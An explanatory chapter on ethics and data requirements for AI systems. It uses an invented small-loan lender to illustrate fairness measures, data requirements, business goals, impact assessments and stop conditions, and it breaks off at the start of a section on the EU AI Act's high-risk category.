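# Ethics Requirements and Data Requirements for AI Software

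## What ethics and data requirements are, and how they differ from functional requirements

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a software system must do and what qualities it must have, then writing down, checking and maintaining those requirements. It developed around programs whose behaviour people wrote out as rules. Software that learns from examples, which is most of what is now called AI, needs two kinds of requirement that older specifications seldom contained. An ethics requirement, sometimes called an "ethical requirement", states what the system must or must not do to respect a value that the people it affects hold or are owed. A data requirement states what the data used for training, testing or input must contain, where they may come from and how good they must be.

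An invented example helps explain both kinds of requirements. A lender wants software to recommend approving or refusing small consumer loans. The recommendations come from a model, a component that learns from the lender's records of past loans. Each record has a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which the model learns to predict. Applicants fall into two groups. Group A makes up 90% of applicants and has a 10% default rate, while group B makes up the other 10% and has a 20% default rate. Out of 10,000 applicants, 900 of the 9,000 in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B would default, for a total of 1,100, or 11%.

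### The usual division

*Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) divides requirements engineering into elicitation (gathering requirements from people, documents and laws), analysis, specification, validation and management. The people consulted in elicitation are stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, pays for, runs or is affected by the system. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan is a stakeholder in the lender's software even though she never uses it.

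A functional requirement specifies what the system must do, such as return a recommendation for each application. A quality requirement specifies how well the system must do this, such as within two seconds or without letting outsiders read the file. The International Requirements Engineering Board's glossary, reproduced in *Innovation Modeling Grid* (2023), uses "non-functional requirement" as the umbrella term for quality requirements and constraints. A constraint is a non-negotiable limit on the project, such as a law, a budget or a forbidden use. Some constraints come from policies, which are rules the organisation has adopted for all its projects. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) groups policies with regulations as "business rules", which exist independently of any one application and often lead to its security and privacy requirements.

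Non-functional requirements have always been harder to specify than functional ones. The same work points out that stakeholders ask for something "fast" or "secure", and that the field has no agreed measure for most qualities other than performance. Ethics requirements have the same problem.

### Where the path from rule to code breaks

In conventional software, developers can trace a requirement from the specification to the code and the tests. An analyst writes that the system shall refuse a loan to anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income, a programmer implements the rule in code, and a tester tries an applicant at 41%. If the system refuses the wrong person, either the rule or the code is wrong, and someone can find the error.

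*How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) calls this way of working deductive. AI development is inductive, because the software's behaviour comes from training data. The lender's developers don't write a rule about income. They choose a learning algorithm and give it past loans, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) borrows a comparison of machine learning to compilation, the step that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program. In this comparison, the code and the training data together are the source text.

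*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) formalizes the same point by describing a system as a configuration c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e), which consists of the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions that turn raw records into model inputs, the trained model, any prompts, and the computing environment. The system's behaviour is a function B(c) of the whole configuration. If the lender retrains its model on another year's loans, the system may refuse different people even though the code hasn't changed.

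So the data partly determine what the system is required to do. Banks and Ashmore, cited by Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues, even hold that the training data provide the functional requirements of an AI system. That seems a little strong, since a person still decides that the system must return a recommendation at all. But the data largely determine which recommendation each person gets. A better analyst would not fully solve this, because developers often turn to machine learning when nobody can write the rule down. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, describe a project that tried to specify what counts as a pedestrian for a self-driving car, where different people would give different definitions.

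A system can be wrong even when its code is correct. One of the four data scientists whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed had seen this happen at a client organisation. Employees there entered data to suit its incentive system, because management also used the data to monitor them. The model did well during development but was useless once deployed, and code review would not have found the fault.

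The lender could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one branch, which serves mostly group B, recorded a loan as "defaulted" after one missed payment, while the other branches waited for three. A missed payment is a proxy for failure to repay, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The records would then show group B defaulting at more than its true 20%, and even a program without bugs would learn to refuse more of the group's members. Accurate records don't fully prevent this, because training can exaggerate a pattern. Vogelsang and Borg cite research in which a word present in 60% of training sentences might appear in 70% of the model's predictions.

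### What ethics requirements cover

Porto, Prado and colleagues (2025) write in *Ethical Requirements in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that ethical requirements derive from ethical principles and codes of conduct, just as legal requirements derive from laws. Their review compiled 18 ethical requirements from the literature, but the list is untidy, with reliability appearing twice and beneficence listed alongside robustness. The seven principles in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) are easier to work with, and most of what projects need falls under six headings.

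Fairness comes up most readily in lending. What Vogelsang and Borg call freedom from discrimination limits a system to distinctions that society and the law accept. A lending model still has to tell applicants apart, so the requirement concerns the grounds for its decisions and their results. Acceptable grounds depend on the setting. Gender is off limits in pricing many kinds of insurance but may be essential in a medical diagnosis. To check results, the lender can compare two groups by wrongful refusal rate, the share of applicants who would have repaid but whom it refuses. Other measures can give different answers. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) reports that fairness requirements have no universal definition and may vary even within one domain, so two lenders could both write "the system shall be fair" and build systems based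 on incompatible definitions of fairness.

Privacy requirements limit what the system may learn or reveal about a person. Lu and colleagues include in transparency both telling people that an AI system is involved and explaining its decisions. Human oversight, which they call "human control of technology", requires a timely process for challenging an output and, in practice, staff who can overrule it. Accountability means that an identifiable person is responsible for each phase of the system's life. Wellbeing, the vaguest requirement and the easiest to forget, means that the system should benefit the people it affects. For the lender, it might mean not recommending a loan whose repayments would leave the borrower unable to pay rent, even if the borrower would probably repay it.

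*An ontology-based approach to engineering ethicality requirements* (2023) uses the term "ethicality requirements", modeled on usability or reliability requirements, because the system, not the requirement, should be ethical.

### What data requirements cover

Alenezi lists sources, access rights, volume, speed of arrival, structure, meaning, freshness, retention and quality thresholds, each of which a team can check. For the lender, the list reduces to where the records come from, whether it has the right to use them for this purpose, what they contain, who assigned the labels and by what rule, how good the records are, and when it must delete them. Lu and colleagues add that the specification should cover the data from collection to disposal and name who is responsible throughout. They single out secondary use, where an organisation wants to reuse data it collected for a different purpose.

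Quantity is the data requirement that people most often get wrong. Vogelsang and Borg conclude from their interviews that a requirement should be about the diversity of the examples rather than their number. In the lending example, a requirement for "at least 10,000 past loans" would provide only 200 defaults from group B if the loans mirror the applicants. If default looks different in the two groups, the model has only those 200 cases from which to learn the difference. A better requirement would set a minimum for each group and outcome. Regulation may also set a minimum. A data scientist in finance told Vogelsang and Borg that models of loan losses had to draw on at least five years of data.

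Another interviewee ranked three data quality properties highest: completeness (whether the data cover the whole range of possible values), consistency of format, and correctness. Correctness depends heavily on how the data were collected, as the example of the branch with one missed payment shows.

Specifying requirements on data can help even when a project starts from whatever data a company has stored, as many do. The most experienced of the four data scientists doubted this, saying "You could try, but it won't help," because the job is to make the most of the data there are. But if the lender's records fall short of a requirement, the lender finds out before spending money on a model, and can look for other data, restrict the model to the applicants it knows about, or give up. Projects can plan for giving up by agreeing in advance on a stop condition, which is a result that ends or suspends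 the work.

### Five differences

Ethics and data requirements overlap. Requiring the training data to represent group B adequately, for example, is a data requirement with an ethical purpose. Alenezi cites findings that teams must often define the qualities of machine-learning systems in terms of data rather than code. Both kinds differ from ordinary functional requirements in ways that affect how a project handles them.

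| | Functional requirement | Ethics requirement | Data requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's example | Return a recommendation for every complete application | Keep wrongful refusal rates in groups A and B close together | Use past loans from both groups, with one rule for the label "defaulted" |
| Who states it | Client and users | Affected people, advocacy groups, legal and ethics experts, regulators, management | Data scientists, domain experts, data providers, lawyers |
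| What it is about | What the system does | What the system does to people | The material from which the behaviour comes |
| Fully or by degree | Usually fully | Bans fully, most others by degree | Permissions fully, quality by degree |
| How to test it | Run a case and compare the output with the expected one | Measure outcomes across groups, try out the appeal process, audit | Inspect the data and their history |
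| When it can change | When the client asks for something else | When law, policy or public expectation shifts, or the system reaches new people | When sources, permissions or the world change |

The first two rows are related. Someone who wants a function will usually ask for it, but an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses has no part in the project and may never learn why she was refused. A tester can also learn very little from her refusal alone, because a wrongful refusal rate is measured over thousands of decisions. The requirement therefore has to come from somebody who looks at all of them. Lu and colleagues accordingly extend the list of people to consult to data subjects, advocacy groups and even the concerned public. Data requirements raise a different problem about who should write them. Vogelsang and Borg found data scientists choosing and preparing the data themselves, and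 argue that such choices need an understanding of the business and its stakeholders that a requirements engineer is better placed to supply.

The contrast between "fully" and "by degree" is less clear for software that learns, because its functional requirements can also be met by degree. No model predicts every default, and one interviewee told Vogelsang and Borg that he counts predictive power as a functional requirement. The choice of measure also matters. Since 89% of the lender's applicants would repay, software that approves everyone is right 89% of the time and would meet a requirement for "at least 85% accuracy" without assessing anyone. A team therefore needs an acceptance criterion (the measurement and threshold by which it will judge the requirement met) that a useless system would fail.

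Alenezi generalises this into a definition. A specification consists of an evaluation dataset D, measures m₁, m₂, …, and a threshold τ for each measure. A configuration c is acceptable if mⱼ(B(c), D) stays within τⱼ for every j. The measures are not averaged, so the system must be accurate enough, fair enough and fast enough all at once. For systems built on large language models, developers increasingly write requirements directly in this form, as a set of examples with scoring rules and pass marks.

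But whether a system passes such a test is judged from a sample. Alenezi calls a test sound at level δ if the chance of accepting an unacceptable configuration is at most δ. How small δ can be depends on how much data there is, which is a problem for small groups. Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 past loans in the usual proportions, and that the true wrongful refusal rate is 10% in both groups. Group A has 810 borrowers who repaid, so the margin of error on its measured rate is roughly two percentage points either way. Group B has only 80, and its margin is about six and a half points. With a margin that wide, the test could flag a model that treats the groups identically or miss one that is biased. A tester checking the functional requirement that the system returns a recommendation doesn't have this problem.

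Older requirements practices help least with change. Functional requirements change when somebody changes them, but the lender's model can start breaking an ethics requirement even if nobody touches the code, the data or the requirement, because the applicants no longer resemble the people in the records. For this reason, Alenezi treats acceptability as a condition to maintain for as long as the system runs. Permission to use data can also change. A data scientist told Vogelsang and Borg that when a person withdraws consent, it is hard to remove that person's data from a trained model without retraining it. Handling any of these changes requires traceability, meaning recorded links from a value or law to a requirement, its test and the test's result, so that when either end of the chain changes, somebody can find the other.

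### New kinds, or old ones under new names?

Researchers disagree about whether ethics and data requirements deserve their own category. Vogelsang and Borg suggest that data requirements may be a new class, and they call freedom from discrimination a new quality requirement that is missing from ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality. Hassine (2025), in *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, argues that collecting traditional requirements is no longer enough to ensure sound outputs. Amaral and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthiness Requirements*, describe "new classes of requirements, concerning ethics, privacy and trust".

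Lu and colleagues use the existing categories of functional and non-functional requirements. They class privacy, safety and security, fairness and human values as non-functional, since designers can handle them much as they handle other qualities. They treat transparency, human control and accountability as functional, because one function can deliver an explanation, another can let a person challenge the output, and a third can trace who was responsible. Legal compliance already had a place in the software engineer Axel van Lamsweerde's classification in *The Anatomy of Requirements* (2019). Data quality has had its own standard, ISO/IEC 25012, since 2008, though Vogelsang and Borg observe that requirements engineers use it less than a better-known related standard.

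For ethics requirements, the second camp has the stronger argument. Its opponents partly concede the point, since a new *quality* requirement is still a quality requirement, and Amaral and colleagues go on to look for the non-functional requirements behind their new classes. The boundary between the categories was never firm either; *Managing Quality Requirements Using Activity-Based Quality Models* (2008) already mentions disputes over the notion of "non-functional". Lu and colleagues' sorting looks too neat on the functional side. The lender could build an appeal button, mark the human control requirement as met, and never overturn a refusal. Porto and colleagues' view that ethical requirements have functional and non-functional aspects fits that case better.

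Data requirements have a stronger claim to novelty. A conventional requirement describes the product, whereas a data requirement such as "one rule for the label" describes the data used to build it, and a team has to settle it before there is a product to test. Such a requirement constrains development, but it also helps determine what the product does.

The techniques researchers use offer some indirect evidence of whether AI needs new ones. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues found 40 papers that elicited requirements for AI with existing techniques, mostly interviews, and 16 that proposed new ones. For specification, 3 papers used existing techniques and 30 proposed new ones. Existing techniques seem to work for asking people what they want but fall short for writing it down. However, academics have more to gain from publishing a new method than from reusing one, so the specification figures probably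 overstate the need for new methods.

Classifying a requirement as non-functional matters in practice mainly because practitioners specify non-functional requirements less often than functional ones. In the survey behind *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), 21 practitioners specified functional requirements for the AI part of their systems, 15 specified data requirements, 7 specified non-functional requirements and 6 specified ethical requirements.

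### What research has tested

A mapping study by Ahmad and colleagues sorts papers on requirements for AI, published from 2010 to mid-2021, by topic and method. It extends an earlier review by the same group (Ahmad, Bano and colleagues), *What's up with Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from 27 studies to 43. The research is recent, with nine in ten of the 43 studies dating from 2017 or later. Thirty included some empirical investigation, most often a case study, and the other 13 proposed an idea or a model without testing it. Data requirements had received more attention than any other topic, though Ahmad and colleagues still noted a lack of research on managing them. Papers on ethics and trustworthy AI contained no empirical tests.

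Research has grown since 2021. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues found 126 studies in a search that ran to July 2023, and *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) describes an active subfield. Despite this growth, *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) still lists capturing model and data requirements as a challenge.

Evaluation of methods for handling ethics requirements has improved somewhat since 2021. Porto and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of ethical requirements published from 2013 to 2024. Nine used case studies for evaluation and six used empirical studies or workshops, so it is no longer true that nobody tests these methods, but 24 had little or no evaluation. The comparison with 2021 is loose, because the review covered ethical requirements in all kinds of software and classed only six of the studies under AI as such. Researchers have put far more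 effort into eliciting and specifying ethics requirements than into checking whether the finished system meets them. Elicitation and specification each featured in 38 of the 47 studies, while validation featured in 11.

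## Deciding whether to use AI, and setting policies, business values and limits

A project can settle a good deal before anyone trains a model. Roughly in order, the team needs to:

1. state the problem, and the decision the software should improve
2. check whether that decision needs AI, and whether suitable data exist
3. name the people the system will affect
4. collect the policies that apply
5. state the business value, meaning the measurable benefit the organisation expects
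6. list the constraints
7. name an owner for each policy, value and constraint
8. agree on stop conditions.

Order matters most in the early steps, because a team that already has a model in mind will probably describe whatever problem that model solves.

### Stating the problem

*From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI projects fail about twice as often as conventional IT projects. It also cites interviews with 65 practitioners, which point to one recurring cause, data scientists receiving a different problem from the one the business wants solved. The paper defines a business problem as a measurable gap that an organisation wants to close. Describing one requires stating the organisation's objectives, the decisions that need support, the gap between current and target performance, and the constraints.

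For the invented lender, "too many customers default" describes the gap but not which decision to improve. The most obvious one is whether to lend to a given applicant, but the lender also decides how much to lend, how to schedule repayments and when to contact a borrower who has missed one. Texting borrowers after their first missed payment is worth trying before anything more elaborate, because the lender can do it without a model and without refusing anyone a loan.

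The lender also has to measure how good its decisions are now, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether the model improved them. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) mentions a list of pitfalls from Siemens that includes having no baseline for the quality of decisions.

Published methods give little attention to deciding whether to use AI. Vogelsang and Borg leave this step out of their process, though they note that machine learning might be the wrong approach. Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz, in *Addressing Challenges in AI-based Systems Development*, add AI practices to a general requirements process, but none to its opening "needs assessment", because they consider the business problem too abstract at that point. That seems a mistake, since it is easiest to abandon the idea of a model then.

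### Whether the decision needs AI, and whether the data exist

Machine learning needs plenty of examples, as well as a decision that nobody can reduce to good rules. BDDS, one of 18 methods that Trabelsi and colleagues review, sorts business situations by similar criteria and recommends AI where the organisation has a lot of data but a poor understanding of what drives the outcome. If the lender's staff already knew that nearly all defaults came from applicants whose repayments exceeded 40% of income, a written rule would be enough, and applicants could read it.

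Having plenty of data isn't enough if the data lack the right examples. Trabelsi and colleagues propose that a team without labeled data rule out supervised learning, which learns from past cases with known answers. Having too few labeled examples of the cases that matter causes nearly the same problem. Sandkuhl describes a bank that wanted to use AI against fraud but had too few examples of fraud to train on. This can happen even when a bank has millions of transactions, because almost all of them are legitimate. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees similarly said "ML won't help" with a disease that has only one recorded case.

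Having few examples also makes a system hard to test. Suppose the lender has ten confirmed cases of forged applications, and a fraud detector catches eight of them. The detector's true catch rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 94%. The lender might avoid training a model by using a general-purpose one from another company, but it would still have only ten cases to test it on. The lender could look for unusual applications without using labels, have staff check a random sample to find more fraud, or keep its manual checks.

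The lender is better placed to predict defaults, since lending to everyone would give it 1,100 defaults in every 10,000 loans. But one branch may have defined "defaulted" differently, and the lender cannot tell from its records whether the people it refused would have repaid.

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) draws a general rule from research on relationship lending, in which a bank relies on what its staff know about a customer. The more a decision depends on context, trust or information that is hard to encode, the stronger the case for combining software with human judgement. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant missed two payments because a factory closed and that she has since found work, while the model has only a record of the missed payments. Lenders therefore have a reason to build software that makes recommendations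 and leaves the decision to staff.

### Breaking down a business goal with GR4ML

After settling on a decision, the team has to connect it to a prediction and to data. GR4ML, a modelling framework from the University of Toronto, does this with three linked diagrams called views. The university's *gr4ml introduction* gives a key question for each view: who needs the system and why, which algorithms can produce the required insights, and how to prepare the data for those algorithms. The elements of each view come from the university's *gr4ml language*.

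In the Business View, the team records the actors, their strategic goals and an indicator for each goal. It then adds the decisions that serve the goals and the questions a decision-maker needs answered. The lender's head of lending wants lower credit losses, and the indicator is the share of loans that default. The decision is whether to approve an application, and the question is "Who will default?" The team records the question's type ("who"), topic (repayment), tense (future) and frequency (every application). It also describes the insight, the output that answers the question. Here the insight is a prediction for each applicant, and the team records its inputs, how often staff will use it and how often the lender must update it.

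In the Analytics Design View, the team turns the insight into an analytics goal, which may be to predict, describe or prescribe. The lender's goal is to predict. The team lists algorithms that could meet this goal and marks how each affects quality requirements. A decision tree, for example, is easier to explain than a neural network. The Data Preparation View then shows the raw tables and how the team cleans and joins them into a dataset. Links connect all three views, so anyone can trace an item of data the lender collects to the decision it supports.

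Nalchigar and Yu, in *Using Conceptual Modeling to Drive Machine Learning Solutions Development*, report a test of the GR4ML framework in healthcare. The organisation hid its existing analytics product from the modellers, who arrived at a description of it by starting from business goals. This suggests that the framework has the concepts it needs. Nalchigar and Yu also report that GR4ML revealed requirements the project would otherwise have missed and helped people in different roles understand each other. The evidence for these benefits is weaker, because it comes from participants' feedback in a single case that the framework's own developers studied. They also found that GR4ML had no guidelines for deciding how much to include in the goal diagrams and no support for prioritising requirements.

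Another weakness is the step from the business question to the choice of task. Trabelsi and colleagues note that practitioners in the healthcare case had to rely on intuition for this step, and none of the other 17 methods they reviewed did better. They sketch some rules to help, which they say still need calibrating in real projects. A question about which category something belongs to suggests classification, one about an amount suggests regression, and one about when something will happen suggests survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event.

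How a lender formulates the question affects applicants. If it asks "Will she default?", the natural outputs are yes and no. If it asks "How large a loan could she repay?", it might offer a smaller loan to an applicant it would otherwise refuse. Trabelsi and colleagues recommend keeping several formulations open and comparing their data needs, feasibility, cost and fit with the business. A lender should also compare how each would affect the applicant.

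GR4ML also makes it easy to overlook a refused loan applicant, because its Business View begins with who needs the system, and she doesn't need it. A team using GR4ML can fix this by adding applicants as actors with their own goals, such as getting an affordable loan or finding out why the lender refused one.

### Who the system affects: an early impact assessment

Only 8 of the 18 methods that Trabelsi and colleagues reviewed record stakeholders as an input. Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz want a data scientist and a legal expert involved from the start, along with a statistician if the team lacks one. None of these experts represents applicants. An impact assessment is a more systematic way to identify whom a system may help or harm, in what way, and how much. The team drafts it before design begins and revises it as the system develops.

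ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is the international standard for such assessments. It offers guidance, so an organisation can't be certified against it. It covers when to carry out and repeat an assessment, who does the work, who approves the result, and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review or a ban. It also says an organisation should document the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and models, and the setting in which people will use it. The organisation should then identify the affected parties, the benefits and harms it can reasonably foresee (including harms from failure and misuse), and the measures it will take in response.

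The EU AI Act separately requires some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights, and IEEE 7000 sets out a fuller process for eliciting and ranking stakeholders' values. At this stage, the lender mainly needs a list of plausible harms that it can act on.

For each harm, the team can forbid the use that causes it, reduce it through a requirement, or accept it with a named person's approval. If none of these is tolerable, the project should stop. The invented lender's assessment might produce the following:

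| Finding | What the lender does with it |
|---|---|
| The model may wrongly refuse group B applicants more often | Ethics requirement: a ceiling on the wrongful refusal rate in each group |
| One branch counted a single missed payment as a default | Data requirement: one rule for the label "defaulted" at every branch |
| Refused applicants cannot tell what to correct | Functional requirement: show staff the main reasons for each recommendation, so that they can pass them on |
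| The sales team could use risk estimates to target people short of money | Constraint: no use of the estimates in marketing |

A finding left out of such a table has no effect on the software. The table is also the first step in making the project traceable, since a tester who later finds a gap between the groups can look up why the ceiling exists and whom it protects.

### Policies, constraints and their owners

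The team needs to find the relevant policies and work out what they mean for this system. *Guidelines for the Ethical Use of AI and Big Data Systems*, by Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, describes four levels of guidance, from abstract values to specific actions. For example, "We treat customers fairly" is at the top level, while "A loan officer reviews every recommended refusal before the applicant hears of it" is near the bottom and is specific enough for a developer to build for.

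Brey and colleagues recommend that the board of directors instruct IT management to adopt ethical guidelines, and then monitor whether it does. They also want an "ethics leader" at each level of the organisation, with the one on the board responsible for the whole. Their guidelines are written for managers and ethics officers, and they concede that the people who operate the systems might not be able to apply them directly, so somebody still has to translate a policy for each project.

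Constraints also come from sources such as laws, budgets, contracts and the impact assessment. They can limit which kinds of model are acceptable. The data scientist in finance whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed often restricted models so that people could see how inputs led to outputs. This made the predictions less accurate, but customers usually preferred it. If a team learns of such a preference only after building a neural network, that work is wasted. Only one of the 18 methods that Trabelsi and colleagues reviewed gave strong support for building constraints into the specification.

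Each item needs an owner, a named person who can explain it, decide whether the project has met it and approve any change. The owner shouldn't gain from relaxing it. If the head of lending has a sales target and also owns the limit on wrongful refusals, refusals may stay within that limit, but it won't restrict loans to people who can't afford them.

### What "fewer defaults" leaves out

A commercial target such as "fewer defaults" can have ethical consequences. Suppose the lender's management asks for 15% fewer defaults. If the lender lent to all 10,000 applicants, 1,100 would default, so the target is 165 fewer. The lender could meet it by refusing everyone in group B, which would prevent 200 defaults, or 18%, but also turn away 800 people who would have repaid.

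Banning the use of group membership would not fully solve the problem, because a model could use something correlated with it, such as postcode. An overall limit on wrongful refusals might not help either. Of the 8,900 applicants who would repay, only 800 (9%) are in group B, so a lender could refuse the entire group and still meet a limit of 10%. The limit has to apply to each group separately.

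Putting the aim in terms of money shows more clearly what is missing. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender g = €100 and a default costs it L = €600. If an applicant's probability of default is p, the lender expects to gain from the loan when

(1 − p)g > pL, or p < g / (g + L) = 100/700 ≈ 14.3%.

By this calculation, the lender would approve an applicant with group A's average risk of 10% and refuse one with group B's average risk of 20%. But the formula gives no weight to what happens to the applicant. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs her h = €100, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If the lender counts her loss equally with its own, the cut-off becomes

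p < (g + h) / (g + h + L) = 200/800 = 25%,

and the applicant with a 20% risk should get the loan. A default hurts the borrower as well, though. If it costs her another €600 in fees and damaged credit, the cut-off is 200/1,400, which brings it back to 14.3%. So considering applicants doesn't always mean lending to more of them.

"Fewer defaults", taken literally, gives no weight to the lender's earnings or to the applicant's loss from a refusal. With g and h both at zero, the cut-off is also zero, and the best policy is to lend to nobody. Management doesn't intend that, so somebody has to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable for each default prevented. If management leaves this out of the business value, a data scientist will decide it when choosing the model's cut-off. Vogelsang and Borg therefore recommend asking early whether the two kinds of error are equally bad.

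### The lender's page

The results of these steps fit on one page. All figures are invented.

| Item | What the lender writes | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help loan officers decide on small consumer loans by recommending approval or refusal | Head of lending |
| Policy | A loan officer reviews every recommended refusal before the applicant hears of it | Board's ethics leader |
| Business value | Prevent at least 400 of the 1,100 defaults expected per 10,000 applicants, while wrongly refusing at most 10% of those who would repay in each group | Finance director, with the ethics leader for the 10% |
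| Constraint 1 | Use only data that the legal department has cleared for this purpose | Head of legal |
| Constraint 2 | Spend no more than €150,000 before the pilot | Finance director |
| Constraint 3 | Never use the risk estimates for marketing | Data protection officer |
| Stop condition 1 | After two weeks, the team cannot find 150 defaults in group B labelled by a single rule | Head of lending |
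| Stop condition 2 | After three months, no version of the model delivers the business value on past loans kept out of its training | Finance director |

The business value is fairly demanding. A wrongful refusal rate of 10% means up to 810 people in group A and 80 in group B, or 890 in total. A model that also catches 400 defaults would refuse 1,290 applicants, 31% of whom would have defaulted. Among 1,290 applicants refused at random, only 11%, or about 142 people, would have defaulted. The ratio of 31% to 11%, about 2.8, is called lift. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees favoured it because customers understand it more easily than most performance measures.

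The 10% ceiling is useful only if the lender can measure it, and a test with just 80 group B borrowers who repaid is too small for that. It is better to discover this while writing the page than at the end of the project.

Both stop conditions have dates. Without dates, a team can always say that the next dataset or algorithm will do better. Half of the methods in Trabelsi and colleagues' review include some check on feasibility, such as criteria for going ahead or stopping. Many also list performance measures without giving a threshold, so nothing triggers a stop.

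### Who writes requirements in practice

Few projects produce a page like this, and requirements specialists seldom write whatever does get documented. For a 2019 study, Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each. Two worked in research and two in industry, one of them on creditworthiness and loan losses. The data scientists made most of the decisions themselves, including how to measure success, and said that customers did not understand the performance measures. Four interviews are too few to show how common this is, and they are now old.

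The survey by Alves and colleagues is much larger. It ran from January to April 2022, and 188 practitioners in 25 countries completed it. Only two described themselves as requirements engineers. When asked who handled requirements for machine learning systems in their organisations, 56% named project leaders, 55% data scientists, 30% business analysts and 11% requirements engineers. Respondents could choose more than one role.

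About 17% said that their projects did not document requirements. The most common format, at 37%, was the notebook, an interactive document in which data scientists write and run code. A notebook is a reasonable place to record how a model performed, but a lawyer or a loan officer is unlikely to look there for a policy. Another 11% said that their projects did not consider non-functional requirements, which include many ethics requirements. Data quality was the leading concern, which 70% of those who answered the question named as critical.

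Alves and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals about half a percentage point wide for the survey's percentages, but with around 170 answers to each question, the sampling error is about seven points either way. They also recruited through partner companies and social media, so the respondents may not be typical. Even so, the gap between 55% for data scientists and 11% for requirements engineers is too large to be sampling error. A more serious limitation is that the survey closed before ChatGPT appeared and before many companies began building on general-purpose models.

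Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues warn that when data scientists lead, the resulting systems can put data quality ahead of what stakeholders need. Respondents' complaints in the 2022 survey suggest a similar problem. The most frequent were about difficulties that better data would not fix: understanding the business problem, unclear goals, and customers or experts who were hard to reach.

*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a different division of work, used in a six-month project in 2025 to build fraud protection for EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company. The product owner, who represents the business's priorities within the team, leads the initial specification, with support from data scientists, engineers, a designer and a domain expert. Ten team members answered a questionnaire, and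 the project lead and EXA's business owner gave interviews. Most found that the specification aligned expectations, but one developer found it long, and several people thought it needed an experienced facilitator. Some worried that it could become a "dead document" that nobody opened again.

### Specifying before anyone knows how well the model will work

Many practitioners would object that all this comes too early. Vogelsang and Borg quote a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka that found requirements to be the hardest part of building machine learning systems. The survey attributed this to the "impossibility of prior estimation or assurance of achievable accuracy". Until the lender trains a model, nobody knows whether preventing 400 defaults is easy or impossible, so the target may seem arbitrary.

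The objection is right that a specification can't promise how accurate a model will be, but it applies much less to the rest of the page. The purpose, the policy of human review, the budget and the ban on marketing don't depend on the model's accuracy. Even for the 400 defaults, the lender only has to state what result would make the system worth using, which it can work out beforehand from the costs of defaults and refusals. If no model achieves that result, the specification has still been useful, because it gives the lender a reason to end the project.

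The lender also has good reason to write down its ceiling before seeing the results, because a team that has spent three months on a model that wrongly refuses 18% of group B will be tempted to decide that 18% is acceptable. The lender may still change the ceiling afterwards, but the owner then has to approve the change and record why.

The EXA project shows how a team can write a specification early, despite incomplete knowledge, by keeping it open to revision. In a single two-week sprint, the team completed its initial specification, first backlogs of work and technical feasibility checks. The checks covered whether the data were available and representative, and whether candidate algorithms could work within the project's limits. The team then built a stand-in that imitated the model's expected output, so that software developers could begin before the real model existed. The team developed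 the model in stages, each with its own measures and acceptance criteria. One stage was a model good enough to deploy and test a business idea, though not yet the best the team could build.

That version of the scam message classifier outperformed EXA's existing fraud prevention. Data scientists credited the early checks with exposing labelling needs and biases that could have compromised the project, and the business owner thought that projects which skip the data check are "doomed to failure". These results are encouraging, but they come from one project with no comparison group, and the lead author helped run the process being judged. The team never found a way to estimate how long machine learning work would take, which the business owner called "the only pain" that no approach had cured.

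The lender's dates are therefore less reliable than its other limits. If it has to extend the three-month period, it should do so only once, give a reason and set a new date.

Specifying data early is harder because a team may not know what a model needs until they have built it. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees complained that the law required him to know this in advance. He might suspect that 20 of 100 possible inputs would be useful without knowing which 20, so he had to ask people for consent to use all 100. The legal department then objected that he was collecting 80 he didn't use. A short feasibility study on data the lender already has the right to use can narrow the list, but it can't show the value of data the lender has never collected. The first specification of that data can only be provisional, and the team should plan to delete whatever turns out to be unnecessary.

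## The legal duties that bind the project from the start

The lender voluntarily chose its 10% ceiling on wrongful refusals and its policy of human review. If it operates in the European Union, the law will soon require it to make and record such choices. The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI. Apart from these bans, its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which belong to categories that can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Several of these duties concern decisions a team makes about its data at the start, so the team should find out early whether its system is high-risk.

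The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. A team working from a 2024 copy of the Act will have the wrong deadlines and look in the wrong place for the rules on sensitive data. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows each addition and deletion.

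### Whether the system is high-risk

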